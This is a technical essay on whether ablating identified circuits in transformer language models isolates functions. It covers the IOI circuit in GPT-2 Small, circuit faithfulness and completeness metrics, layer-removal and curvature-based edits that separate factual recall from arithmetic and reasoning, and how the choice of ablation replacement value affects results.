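# Whether ablating identified circuits isolates functions in transformer language models

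## What is a circuit, and what is ablation meant to show?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of this research on language models has two steps. Researchers first look for a circuit, a small set of a model's parts and the connections between them that they claim produces the model's behaviour on one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then test the claim by ablating those parts, which means replacing their activations (the numbers the parts output as the model processes text) with values that carry no information about the task. After this replacement, they measure what the model can no longer do. Neurologists reason similarly when they infer a brain region's role from what patients lose after an injury to it.

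A model can fail after such an ablation even if no single capacity is located in the ablated circuit. How much an ablation can establish depends on how transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine the outputs of their parts.

### The residual stream

A transformer language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converting these scores into probabilities. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers usually assemble circuits from these heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter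 model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that circuit researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

No component overwrites the vector that it reads. It adds its output to that vector, so at any depth the vector is a running sum:

vector entering a layer = token embedding + outputs of all components in earlier layers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. What a head adds in layer 2 is still in the sum when layer 11 reads it, unless a component in between has added its negative. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) accordingly represents a transformer as a graph with an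 edge from each component to every later component.

Zeroing one head in layer 3 removes its output from the sum and also changes the input to all later components, whose outputs may then change too. The effect that a researcher measures at the model's output therefore combines the loss of the head's own output with all those later changes.

However, many of the possible connections may be useless for a given task. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. If most connections are useless for a task, a small subgraph could account for the model's performance on it. The circuit hypothesis, named in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), is that language models implement their capabilities through small subnetworks.

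### Mary and John

The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

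Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The logit difference has become a common metric for good reasons. It cancels out the effect of a component that raises the scores of both names equally, perhaps because the component signals only that some name should follow. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so it can be split into contributions from single components, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend it, partly because it can detect components that work against the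 right answer. However, the difference can grow when the wrong name's score drops and the right name's score doesn't improve, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the separate scores as well.

### Patching and ablation

To learn which components matter, researchers intervene on them. In activation patching, they run the model on one sentence, save its activations, then run it on a second sentence and overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one. Suppose the second sentence is the one about Mary and John, and the first has the same grammar but three unrelated names. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second makes the logit difference collapse, researchers can conclude only that the head's output carried something that distinguishes the two sentences. The experiment doesn't detect components that handle what both sentences share, such as the fact that a name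 should come next.

Ablation is the form of this intervention that serves to break a behaviour. Researchers can apply it to any unit of the model: a component, a single neuron, a learned feature, a subspace of the residual stream or a whole layer. The replacement value distinguishes its common forms:

- Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average activation over a reference set of inputs.
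- Resample ablation sets it to the activation that the unit has on some other input, so it is activation patching with a deliberately wrong source.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because, they argue, zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a unit's average output as a constant offset. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name appears in a certain position but removes which name it is. The choice of replacement value can change the conclusions drawn about a circuit.

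### How the circuit came to light

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output using path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes a head's output only along selected routes. For example, it can change what a head sends directly to the logits while the other attention heads still receive that head's original output.

Patching the direct path to the logits had large effects for a few late heads. For heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), it sharply reduced the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, these heads put most of their attention, 0.59 on average, on the indirect object, and they copy the token they attend to. Given a name, they place it among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them name-mover heads. Two other heads,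 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to and are called negative name movers.

Path patching into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head directs its attention, then identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that help direct the name movers' attention to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching all four shifted that attention back towards "John". These are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. They depend on earlier heads that respond to the repetition of "John" and pass on mainly the position of its first occurrence.

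The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including backup heads that copy the name only after the main name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues put the circuit at 1.1% of the model, but they counted pairs of a head and a token position. As a share of heads, it is 18% (26 of 144). They also left all MLP blocks running throughout. Ablating every MLP block after the first made the model unable to do the task, so they mapped only the attention part of a larger mechanism.

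### The tests

**Faithfulness** is how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mean-ablating all heads outside the IOI circuit left a logit difference of 3.10, 87% of the full model's 3.56.

A bare percentage of this kind flatters a circuit whenever the model scores above zero with no help from any component. Many later papers therefore use a normalised version, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define as

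F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the full model's score, m_C the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m_0 the score with every component ablated. If a model's logit difference falls from 4.0 to 1.0 under total ablation, and the circuit alone reaches 2.5, the bare ratio is 2.5/4.0, or 63%. The normalised faithfulness F is 1.5/3.0, or 0.5, because it subtracts the 1.0 that remains under total ablation from both scores. An F of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and an F of 1 means that it matches the full model. F can also exceed 1. If the same circuit scored 4.6 alone, F would be 1.2, which suggests that the circuit leaves out components that lower the score, such as the negative name movers.

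Researchers seldom require a faithfulness of 1, because faithfulness rises quickly as a circuit grows and then slowly as they add many components with small effects. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, take the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85. An average can also hide errors that cancel out, with the circuit too strong on some sentences and too weak on others. Shi and colleagues compared circuit and model sentence by sentence, reasoning that two equivalent systems should each beat the other about half the time. The IOI circuit failed that test.

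To test **necessity**, researchers do the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. Removing a large enough part of any network does some harm, so a drop in performance means little without a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) use as their control the ablation of a random set of components outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as accuracy after the control ablation minus accuracy after the circuit ablation, divided by the intact model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90% for the intact model, 80% after the control ablation and 35% after the circuit ablation, necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

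Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the IOI circuit harms performance on the task significantly more than knocking out random circuits of the same size. The circuit failed their stricter test, which requires the model's performance without the circuit to be statistically independent of the full model's performance. Some of the information relevant to the task remains elsewhere in GPT-2 Small.

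**Completeness** means that the circuit includes every component that carries out the task, even those that act only after others are removed. Wang and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains of components, either of which can produce the answer alone. One chain would be perfectly faithful but would leave out the other. To test completeness, they remove the same set of heads from the isolated circuit and from the full model and compare the two scores, which should stay close whichever set they remove. The scores stayed close for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search that added heads one at a time to widen the gap found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, against a starting score of 3.56, so the 26 heads are not a complete circuit.

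Many later papers use a measure that takes less compute. They ablate the circuit and put the model's resulting score into the formula for F in place of m_C. *Sparse Feature Circuits* does this, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents this measure, completeness, alongside faithfulness. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The completeness measure is in effect the necessity experiment without its random control.

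**Minimality** means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each head in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found a condition under which removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, usually after similar heads had already been removed. This is a low bar, since the change is small and has to appear under only one favourable condition. Shi and colleagues tested connections instead of heads, comparing each with connections they had added at random, and could delete about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness.

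Shi and colleagues ran their three strict tests (equivalence, statistical independence after removal, and minimality) on six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. The IOI circuit passed none, although it was very different from a random subnetwork.

### Three claims about a circuit

Readers can easily draw a much stronger conclusion about a circuit than results like these support, so three claims need to be distinguished.

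The participation claim is that the circuit's components contribute to the answer in normal operation. The dependence claim is that the capacity relies on the circuit, so the model does much worse without it. The isolation claim is that ablating the circuit removes the capacity and leaves other capacities intact. This requires specificity, meaning that the ablation damages the circuit's own task more than other tasks, and the full claim requires that other tasks are not damaged at all. The three claims therefore lead to different predictions for GPT-2 Small after the IOI circuit is removed.

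| Claim | The IOI task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The logit difference changes, unless other components make up the loss | No prediction |
| Dependence | It falls much further than after ablation of a matched random set | No prediction |
| Isolation | It falls to the level of the fully ablated model | No change: the model still completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year |

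A component can take part in a behaviour without the behaviour depending on it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which components A and B both feed C, and either is enough for C to work (an OR gate). Ablating A or B alone changes nothing. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), ablating either one breaks the behaviour. An experimenter who sees no drop after ablating one component therefore cannot tell whether it is idle or redundant. High faithfulness does not show that the model needs the circuit either, because running the circuit by itself does not show how the model performs without it. Hanna and colleagues describe circuits as both necessary and sufficient for a task, but their rule for selecting a circuit, a faithfulness of at least 0.85, tests only sufficiency.

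Ablation can show that a task depends on a component without showing that the component is specific to that task. As Li and Subramani observe, a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. The first MLP block of GPT-2 Small may be an example. It was the only MLP block whose removal by itself spoiled the IOI task, but that is no reason to think it specializes in choosing between names. Hanna and colleagues raise the same objection to a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who identified a "core linguistic region", a set of parameters that harmed a model's abilities across languages when set to zero. Zhang and colleagues had not checked whether this harmed language selectively, so the region might matter for the model's abilities in general.

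Only tests on other tasks can support the isolation claim, and neuropsychology has terms for the possible outcomes. In a single dissociation, damage to one part impairs task A and spares task B. A double dissociation also requires that damage to another part impairs B and spares A. If ablating the IOI circuit impaired GPT-2 Small's choice between Mary and John but not its handling of years, that would be a single dissociation. It would be a double dissociation if ablating the circuit for years also impaired the model's handling of years but not its choice between Mary and John.

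## Can factual recall and reasoning be switched off separately?

Factual recall and reasoning seem like a good pair for testing whether ablation isolates functions. A model has to retrieve a fact it stored during training to complete "The capital of France is", but it has to combine information from the prompt to work out the length of a journey from the times given there. If separate sets of components did these two jobs, ablating one set would remove one ability and leave the other intact.

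Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) claim in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* to have found separate sets of components for recall and reasoning. The effects they report are small, though, and in larger experiments the boundary between the two falls in a different place.

### Sixty questions about geography

Fartale and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba with 28 layers of 28 attention heads. They had another language model list countries with their capitals and continents, then put these facts into templates to make 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in.

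They then looked for components that behave differently on the two kinds of question. For each head, they computed five statistics on how it distributes its attention from the last token of the question, such as the largest weight on any one token. A head counted as specialised if at least three of the five statistics differed between recall and reasoning by more than one standard deviation and also passed a strict significance test. This produced 239 recall, 219 reasoning and 125 mixed heads. A similar comparison of whole layers produced 15 recall, 3 reasoning and 10 mixed layers.

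A later version of the paper reports how much accuracy the model lost when they disabled each circuit:

| Ablation | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Control | −2% | −2% |

Each ablation impairs the task it targets and lowers performance on the other task about as much as the control ablation does. This fits the definition of a double dissociation, although what a double dissociation proves about a model is a separate question.

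The 15% recall loss is only four or five answers out of 30, and the 14% reasoning loss is about four. Since the control ablation also caused a 2% loss on both tasks, only about 13 points of the recall loss and 12 points of the reasoning loss come from the choice of circuit. Unless the model was doing badly to begin with, most of each capacity survived. The isolation claim requires much larger losses. Either the circuits leave out most of the components behind the two capacities, or other components make up for the loss (self-repair).

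The smallest numbers in the table are also odd. A single pass over 30 questions, each marked right or wrong, cannot produce a 2% loss, because each answer is worth 3.3 points. The figures must be averages over several runs, or come from another scoring method or set of questions.

### Problems within the paper

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, does not contain this table. According to its abstract, disabling the recall circuits cuts fact retrieval by up to 15% and leaves reasoning intact, and the two abilities rely on "separable but interacting circuits". The body of that version does not support these causal claims. Its results section describes only the statistical comparisons of activations, and Fartale and colleagues later write that technical constraints on head ablations limited their causal tests, that validation through ablation was inconclusive, and that future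 studies should carry out circuit ablation.

The later table doesn't report how many components each ablation removed or how accurate the intact model was, and a reader needs both to interpret the results. The 239 recall heads are 30% of the model's heads, and the 15 recall layers are more than half of its layers. If the ablation removed all of them, it is surprising that the model kept most of its recall. If it removed only a few, the results apply to those few and not to the whole set selected statistically. The number removed also matters for the control, because a matched control like the one Li and Subramani use has to remove the same number of components.

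The paper has other inconsistencies. The first version's abstract names two model families, Qwen and LLaMA, and the latest abstract names three, but the experiments cover one model. The introduction describes puzzles inspired by the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages, but the dataset consists of geography questions. The text associates recall with earlier layers and multi-step reasoning with deeper ones, but the table of specialised layers lists layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning and layers ranging from 3 to 25 for recall. The heads reported to have the strongest preference for reasoning include some in layers 21, 26 and 27, none of which the table lists for reasoning.

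How the components were selected may explain some of this. Fartale and colleagues describe the two templates as equal in linguistic complexity, but the recall question about France has 6 words and the reasoning question has 17. A longer prompt gives each head more tokens to attend to, which can change its attention statistics even if the kind of processing stays the same. That could be why 74% of all heads counted as specialised and no layer counted as unspecialised. A component whose activity differs between two sets of prompts may still be useless for both tasks, or essential for both.

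### Removing one layer at a time

Experiments on standard benchmarks, with hundreds of questions per task, give stronger evidence. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed whole layers instead of looking for circuits. They removed each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in turn by setting all the weights of its heads and MLP block to zero.

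After each removal, they tested the model on two mathematics benchmarks and one recall benchmark. For mathematics, they used 1,000 primary-school word problems sampled from GSM8K and the 500 problems in MATH500, which cover seven areas of mathematics. For recall, they used 1,000 trivia questions sampled from TriviaQA and gave the model no supporting text.

Mathematics depended heavily on a few layers. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, lowered accuracy by 60–80% from the baseline. On TriviaQA, no single layer stood out, and even the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by only 10–30%. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions further trained by instruction tuning, distillation from a stronger model or reinforcement learning. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the pattern forms in pre-training and persists through later training.

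Removing Qwen's layer 23 ruins mathematics and mostly spares trivia. This is a single dissociation, since no layer's removal harmed trivia and spared mathematics. Removing some layers harmed everything. Qwen could not write coherent text without layer 1, and Llama could not when either of its first two layers was removed. If Fartale and colleagues number layers in the same way, one of their three "reasoning" layers is one that Qwen needs to write coherent text.

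The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. In two of them, the model kept the steps in order but could no longer calculate reliably. One problem says that Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how many hours she needs for 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen still set up the solution correctly: it calculated a rate of 0.4 pages per minute, divided 120 by 0.4, and converted minutes into hours. But it got 2,400 from the division instead of 300, and answered 30 hours instead of 5. Without layer 15, Llama divided 20 by 8 and got 4.

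Members of the same group tested arithmetic directly in a follow-up, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026). They gave the models 200 short problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only whether each model gave the correct digit the highest probability as its next token. The models did not have to write out any steps. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still reduced accuracy substantially, and these were roughly the layers whose removal hurt GSM8K. So the ablation damages arithmetic itself, which accounts for at least part of the loss on word problems.

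"Reasoning layers" would be too broad a name for these layers, even though GSM8K is a reasoning benchmark, because an ablation that leaves the plan intact but causes errors in the division has not removed reasoning in general. "Arithmetic layer" would be too narrow for Qwen's layer 23. Shrestha and colleagues also tested the models on writing code, and removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced brackets, so both calculating and closing brackets depend on it. Removing layers hardly affected the summarising of news articles, except when it made the model's text degenerate in general.

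Retraining does not easily restore the lost ability. Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of the layers from several models, then trained the pruned models on answers written by the original models. Performance on multiple-choice benchmarks recovered to as much as 90% of the baseline. But even after they retrained all the weights on GSM8K's training problems, Llama scored 51.5% on GSM8K, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen scored 65.2%, compared with 89.4%.

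### Long answers and scoring

Mathematics might look more fragile than recall only because the answers are longer. Suppose an ablation lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 100% to 80%. A one-step trivia answer is then right 80% of the time, and a six-step word problem is right 0.8⁶ of the time, or 26%. The first score falls by 20% and the second by 74%, close to the pattern Nepal and colleagues found, even though the ablation did the same damage to each step.

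The single-digit test weakens this objection, because arithmetic failed even when the model had to produce only one token. Ruling the objection out would require an equally short test of recall on the same ablated models. The TriviaQA scores may also overstate recall, because Nepal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response.

The scoring method can change which layers seem to matter. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When they scored the models by the probabilities assigned to the answers, only the first few layers mattered. Removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially when the models had to write out answers to the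 same questions.

Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that knowledge and retrieval sit in shallow layers and that reasoning relies on deep ones. Their evidence for shallow knowledge comes largely from tests scored by probability. For example, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Their evidence for deep reasoning comes from GSM8K with written answers, where removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B could lower accuracy by more than 0.5, although layer 6 is not deep in a 36-layer model. When they tested mathematics by probability scoring, on the MathQA benchmark, no removal lowered accuracy by more than 0.08, and the largest drops came from early layers. Some of the apparent difference between recall and reasoning therefore comes from the difference in scoring method.

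The comparison by Nepal and colleagues avoids this problem because the models wrote out their answers on both tasks, but the answers were short on one task and long on the other.

### Sorting weights by how widely the model uses them

Whole layers are coarse units, since a layer that matters for arithmetic will also contain much else. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead split a model's weights by how many different inputs rely on them, without deciding beforehand which parts serve which task.

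Their measure is the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's error in predicting the next token rises when its weights move in a given direction. For one memorised passage, the loss is steep in a few directions, because a small change to the weights is enough to make the model lose the exact wording. Each passage has different steep directions, so they look mostly flat when the loss is averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts depend on stay steep in the average. Removing the flat directions should therefore remove what the model uses only occasionally.

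Computing the full curvature of a large model is not feasible, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation. For a weight matrix W in an MLP block, they recorded two things over about 20 million tokens of text: the activations a that enter the matrix, and the gradients g, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the matrix's output. From these they computed two matrices,

A = average of a aᵀ and G = average of g gᵀ

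and approximated the curvature by combining them. Let v_j be the eigenvectors of A (its characteristic directions), with eigenvalues μ_j, and let u_i be the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ_i. The weight matrix is then a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

The curvature of each piece is λ_i μ_j. Merullo and colleagues ranked the pieces by this number and kept them from the top down until the kept pieces made up 60% of the total curvature. They deleted the rest. They applied this edit to two of the three weight matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, so that they could check which passages it had memorised. The edited model kept the following share of its original accuracy:

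| Task | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Performance in this table falls more on mathematics than on factual recall, and hardly at all on logical reasoning. Since most people would count mathematics as reasoning, the edit didn't separate recall from reasoning. The two rows about answering questions form the best controlled comparison, because some benchmarks appear in both. TriviaQA, for instance, becomes an open-book test when the prompt includes the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could still understand a question, find the answer in a text and write it down, but it had more trouble when it had to supply the fact itself.

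The model's accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, but its accuracy on the rarest ones, such as who runs a given company, fell by as much as 78% relative to the baseline. This fits the idea behind the method, since many texts mention the largest city of France and few mention the chief executive of a mid-sized firm. Factual recall may therefore not be a single capacity with a single location. A model might store widely repeated facts in shared directions and rare ones in directions that little else uses.

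The arithmetic errors resemble those in the layer experiments. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the edited model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic facts as it memorised other facts, or that precise calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. Their data don't show which explanation is right. Under either one, arithmetic is closer to recall than you would expect from its inclusion in reasoning benchmarks.

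The edit comes closer to switching something off than any of the layer removals. It reduces recitation of memorised text from nearly 100% to 3–16% while leaving logical reasoning near its baseline. However, at least 74% of ordinary factual recall survives. The edit also does some general harm, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84. Deleting the flat directions damages recall and spares logic, but no matching edit does the reverse.

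Retained accuracy has the same weakness as a bare faithfulness percentage, because it includes what a model can score by guessing. One of the logic tests, Boolean Expressions, has only two possible answers, so a model that scored 80% before an ablation and could only guess afterwards would still retain 50/80, or 63%, of its score. This is unlikely to overturn the result for logic, because a model that could only guess after the ablation would retain 95% only if its original score was barely above chance. However, the percentages in the table are not strictly comparable from row to row.

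### A single direction

The experiments so far treat recall and reasoning as separate functions that might be located in different parts of the model. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controls the balance between them. If they are right, pushing a model away from one capacity pushes it towards the other.

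To find the direction, they collected questions that call for reasoning and questions that call for memory. Some came from benchmarks of a clear type, such as GSM8K for reasoning and PopQA, a set of factual questions, for memory. They sorted the questions of MMLU-Pro by asking GPT-4o to score each one between 0 and 1 for how much reasoning it needed. They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

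r = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on memory questions

To steer the model, they added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model was answering, changing an activation h to h + αr. A positive α moves the model towards its typical state on reasoning questions, and a negative α moves it towards its typical state on memory questions.

The direction separated the two groups of questions in all four models tested (LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B). Within MMLU-Pro, a question's position along the direction also rose with the reasoning score GPT-4o gave it, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B. Steering with a positive α raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro from 29.2% to 44.7%, and steering with a negative α raised its accuracy on the memory half from 37.5% to 50.1%. Most gains were much smaller.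 On GSM8K they ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 points, and on two combinations of model and benchmark there was no gain.

The gains depend on knowing the type of question in advance, because Hong and colleagues chose the sign of α to match it. They tuned the size of α on validation data. They also tested steering on 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction contradicted their label. Steering raised accuracy on these from 0 to 21%, but accuracy could only rise, and changing the answers at random would also have corrected some.

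The most relevant result for ablation comes from varying α on the same benchmarks. As α rose, accuracy improved on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which uses GSM8K's problems with changed numbers. As α fell below zero, accuracy dropped on GSM-Symbolic and rose on the memory half of MMLU-Pro. This shows a trade-off between two capacities along one axis, but not that the same components carry out both. A direction could select which components the model relies on, even if those components are elsewhere in the model. Ablating that direction would change how often the model uses each capacity without removing either.

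*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), a single-author follow-up preprint, raises doubts about what the direction represents. Nabi repeated the separation test on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. Prompt length alone distinguished MATH-500 problems from PopQA questions with about 96.5% accuracy, so Nabi built a new set of 400 questions in which the reasoning and recall prompts had similar lengths. On this set, length alone gave 65% accuracy, and a single direction in the model's activations gave 99.75%.

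But a simple classifier using only which words appeared in each question reached 96%. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so a direction that separates them may represent topic or wording as much as a mode of thinking. Hong and colleagues partly answer this concern, since their direction also ordered questions within MMLU-Pro and worked across English and Chinese. However, subject and reasoning demand are also correlated within MMLU-Pro, where physics questions tend to need more reasoning than history questions. The concern is stronger for the heads that Fartale and colleagues selected by comparing two templates.

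Nabi also compared the base model with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly in the trained model, but it differed from the base model's direction. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and it fell as low as 0.17 in the middle layers. A researcher who ablated the base model's direction in the trained model would therefore have partly removed something else. Nabi did not intervene on the models, so the study does not show whether either direction causes reasoning or recall.

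### Reasoning as a chain of recalls

Recall and reasoning may be hard to separate because many reasoning questions consist of several recalls. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to retrieve the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. The reasoning in this kind of question, called a two-hop question, lies in using the first result to make the second retrieval.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built an attribution graph, which maps how learned features influence each other on the way to one output. A learned feature is a pattern in the activations that an auxiliary network has learned to detect, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. In the graph, features related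 to Dallas activate features related to Texas, which combine with features related to naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin".

The researchers then intervened on the model to check that it used the intermediate step. When they suppressed the Texas features, the features that promote "Austin" weakened. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The second hop therefore retrieves the capital of whatever state the first hop supplies.

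Here, the same features are both the output of a recall and a premise of an inference. Ablating the step from Dallas to Texas would lower the model's scores on both a recall test ("Which state is Dallas in?") and a reasoning test, even though the model could still chain two facts. The reasoning score could fall further than the recall score. If each retrieval succeeds 85% of the time after an ablation, and the two succeed independently, the model would answer a two-hop question correctly only about 72% of the time (0.85²).

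Fartale and colleagues found that disabling their recall circuit lowered scores by 15% on recall questions but only 2% on reasoning questions. The reasoning score probably fell so little because the template includes the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, so the model doesn't have to recall either one and can even copy "Europe" from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues would call these reasoning questions open-book and the recall questions closed-book, and their edit to OLMo-2 also spared open-book answers. A question such as "On which continent is the country whose capital is Paris?" would require the model to recall both facts, so successfully ablating recall would probably lower the reasoning score too.

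A model can also answer an apparent reasoning question from memory. The attribution graph for the Dallas question contains a direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin" alongside the path through Texas, presumably because the two cities often appear together in text. When Hong and colleagues steered models slightly away from reasoning (α = −0.05), GSM8K accuracy rose a little, and stronger steering reduced it less than it reduced accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. They suggest that the models had seen some GSM8K problems in training and partly remembered the answers. If so, ablating a recall circuit could lower a model's score on a reasoning benchmark without affecting its reasoning.

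## Does the result depend on how the circuit was found and ablated?

Nepal and colleagues removed layers by setting their weights to zero, while Wang and colleagues removed attention heads by replacing their outputs with an average. The resulting percentage losses measure different things because every ablation removes information and inserts another value, and both changes contribute to the damage. The damage also depends on how the researchers selected the units, and readers can judge its size only by comparing it with the damage an arbitrary ablation would do.

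### What the replacement puts in

Suppose a unit outputs 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural, and a later head uses this value to choose between "is" and "are". Zero ablation replaces the value with 0, which the head never received during training. This removes the distinction between singular and plural, but also the constant part of the signal, roughly 5, which other components may rely on. Mean ablation replaces the value with 5, which removes the distinction and keeps the constant part, but the unit never normally outputs 5 either. Resample ablation uses the unit's output from another sentence, which is a normal 4 or 6, but if one subject is singular and the other plural, the head gets a clear signal for the wrong verb.

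A model can fail after zero ablation because it lacks information or because its activations have left the range in which its later layers work properly. Hanna and colleagues point out that the drop in performance doesn't show which happened. They consider mean ablation less harmful but say it can still push activations out of range. They prefer activation patching from a closely matched input, for example replacing activations from "The keys on the cabinet" with those from "The key on the cabinet". This method, often called counterfactual ablation, leaves in everything the two phrases share.

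Mean ablation can leave shared information in too. The average that Wang and colleagues used keeps the information that a name comes next, which a zero does not carry. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude that the choice of replacement value partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation over IOI sentences suits one who only wants to know how the model picks the right name. Mean ablation over ordinary web text would suit the first researcher better than the second, so "mean ablation" is an incomplete description without the reference set.

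### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. In deletion, later components lose the information that the original value carried about the input. In spoofing, the replacement carries different information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with what the remaining components supply and make later activations incoherent. Replacing the value for a singular subject with 6 is spoofing, and it does harm even though 6 is a normal value.

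They then define what it means to remove a unit completely. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let M_A(x, a) be its output when unit A has the activation a and everything else runs as usual. An ablation is total if the ablated model's output is

M_A(X, Ã), where Ã is independent of the input X

Zero and mean ablation are total, meaning they remove all the information a component carries about the input, because they insert the same value for every input. Resample ablation is also total when it draws the other input independently. Counterfactual ablation is only partial because the replacement comes from a prompt that resembles the original and may carry some of the same information.

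All total ablations delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any difference in damage between them to spoofing. They look for the total ablation that does the least harm, which they call optimal ablation. It replaces the activation with the constant

a* = arg min over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

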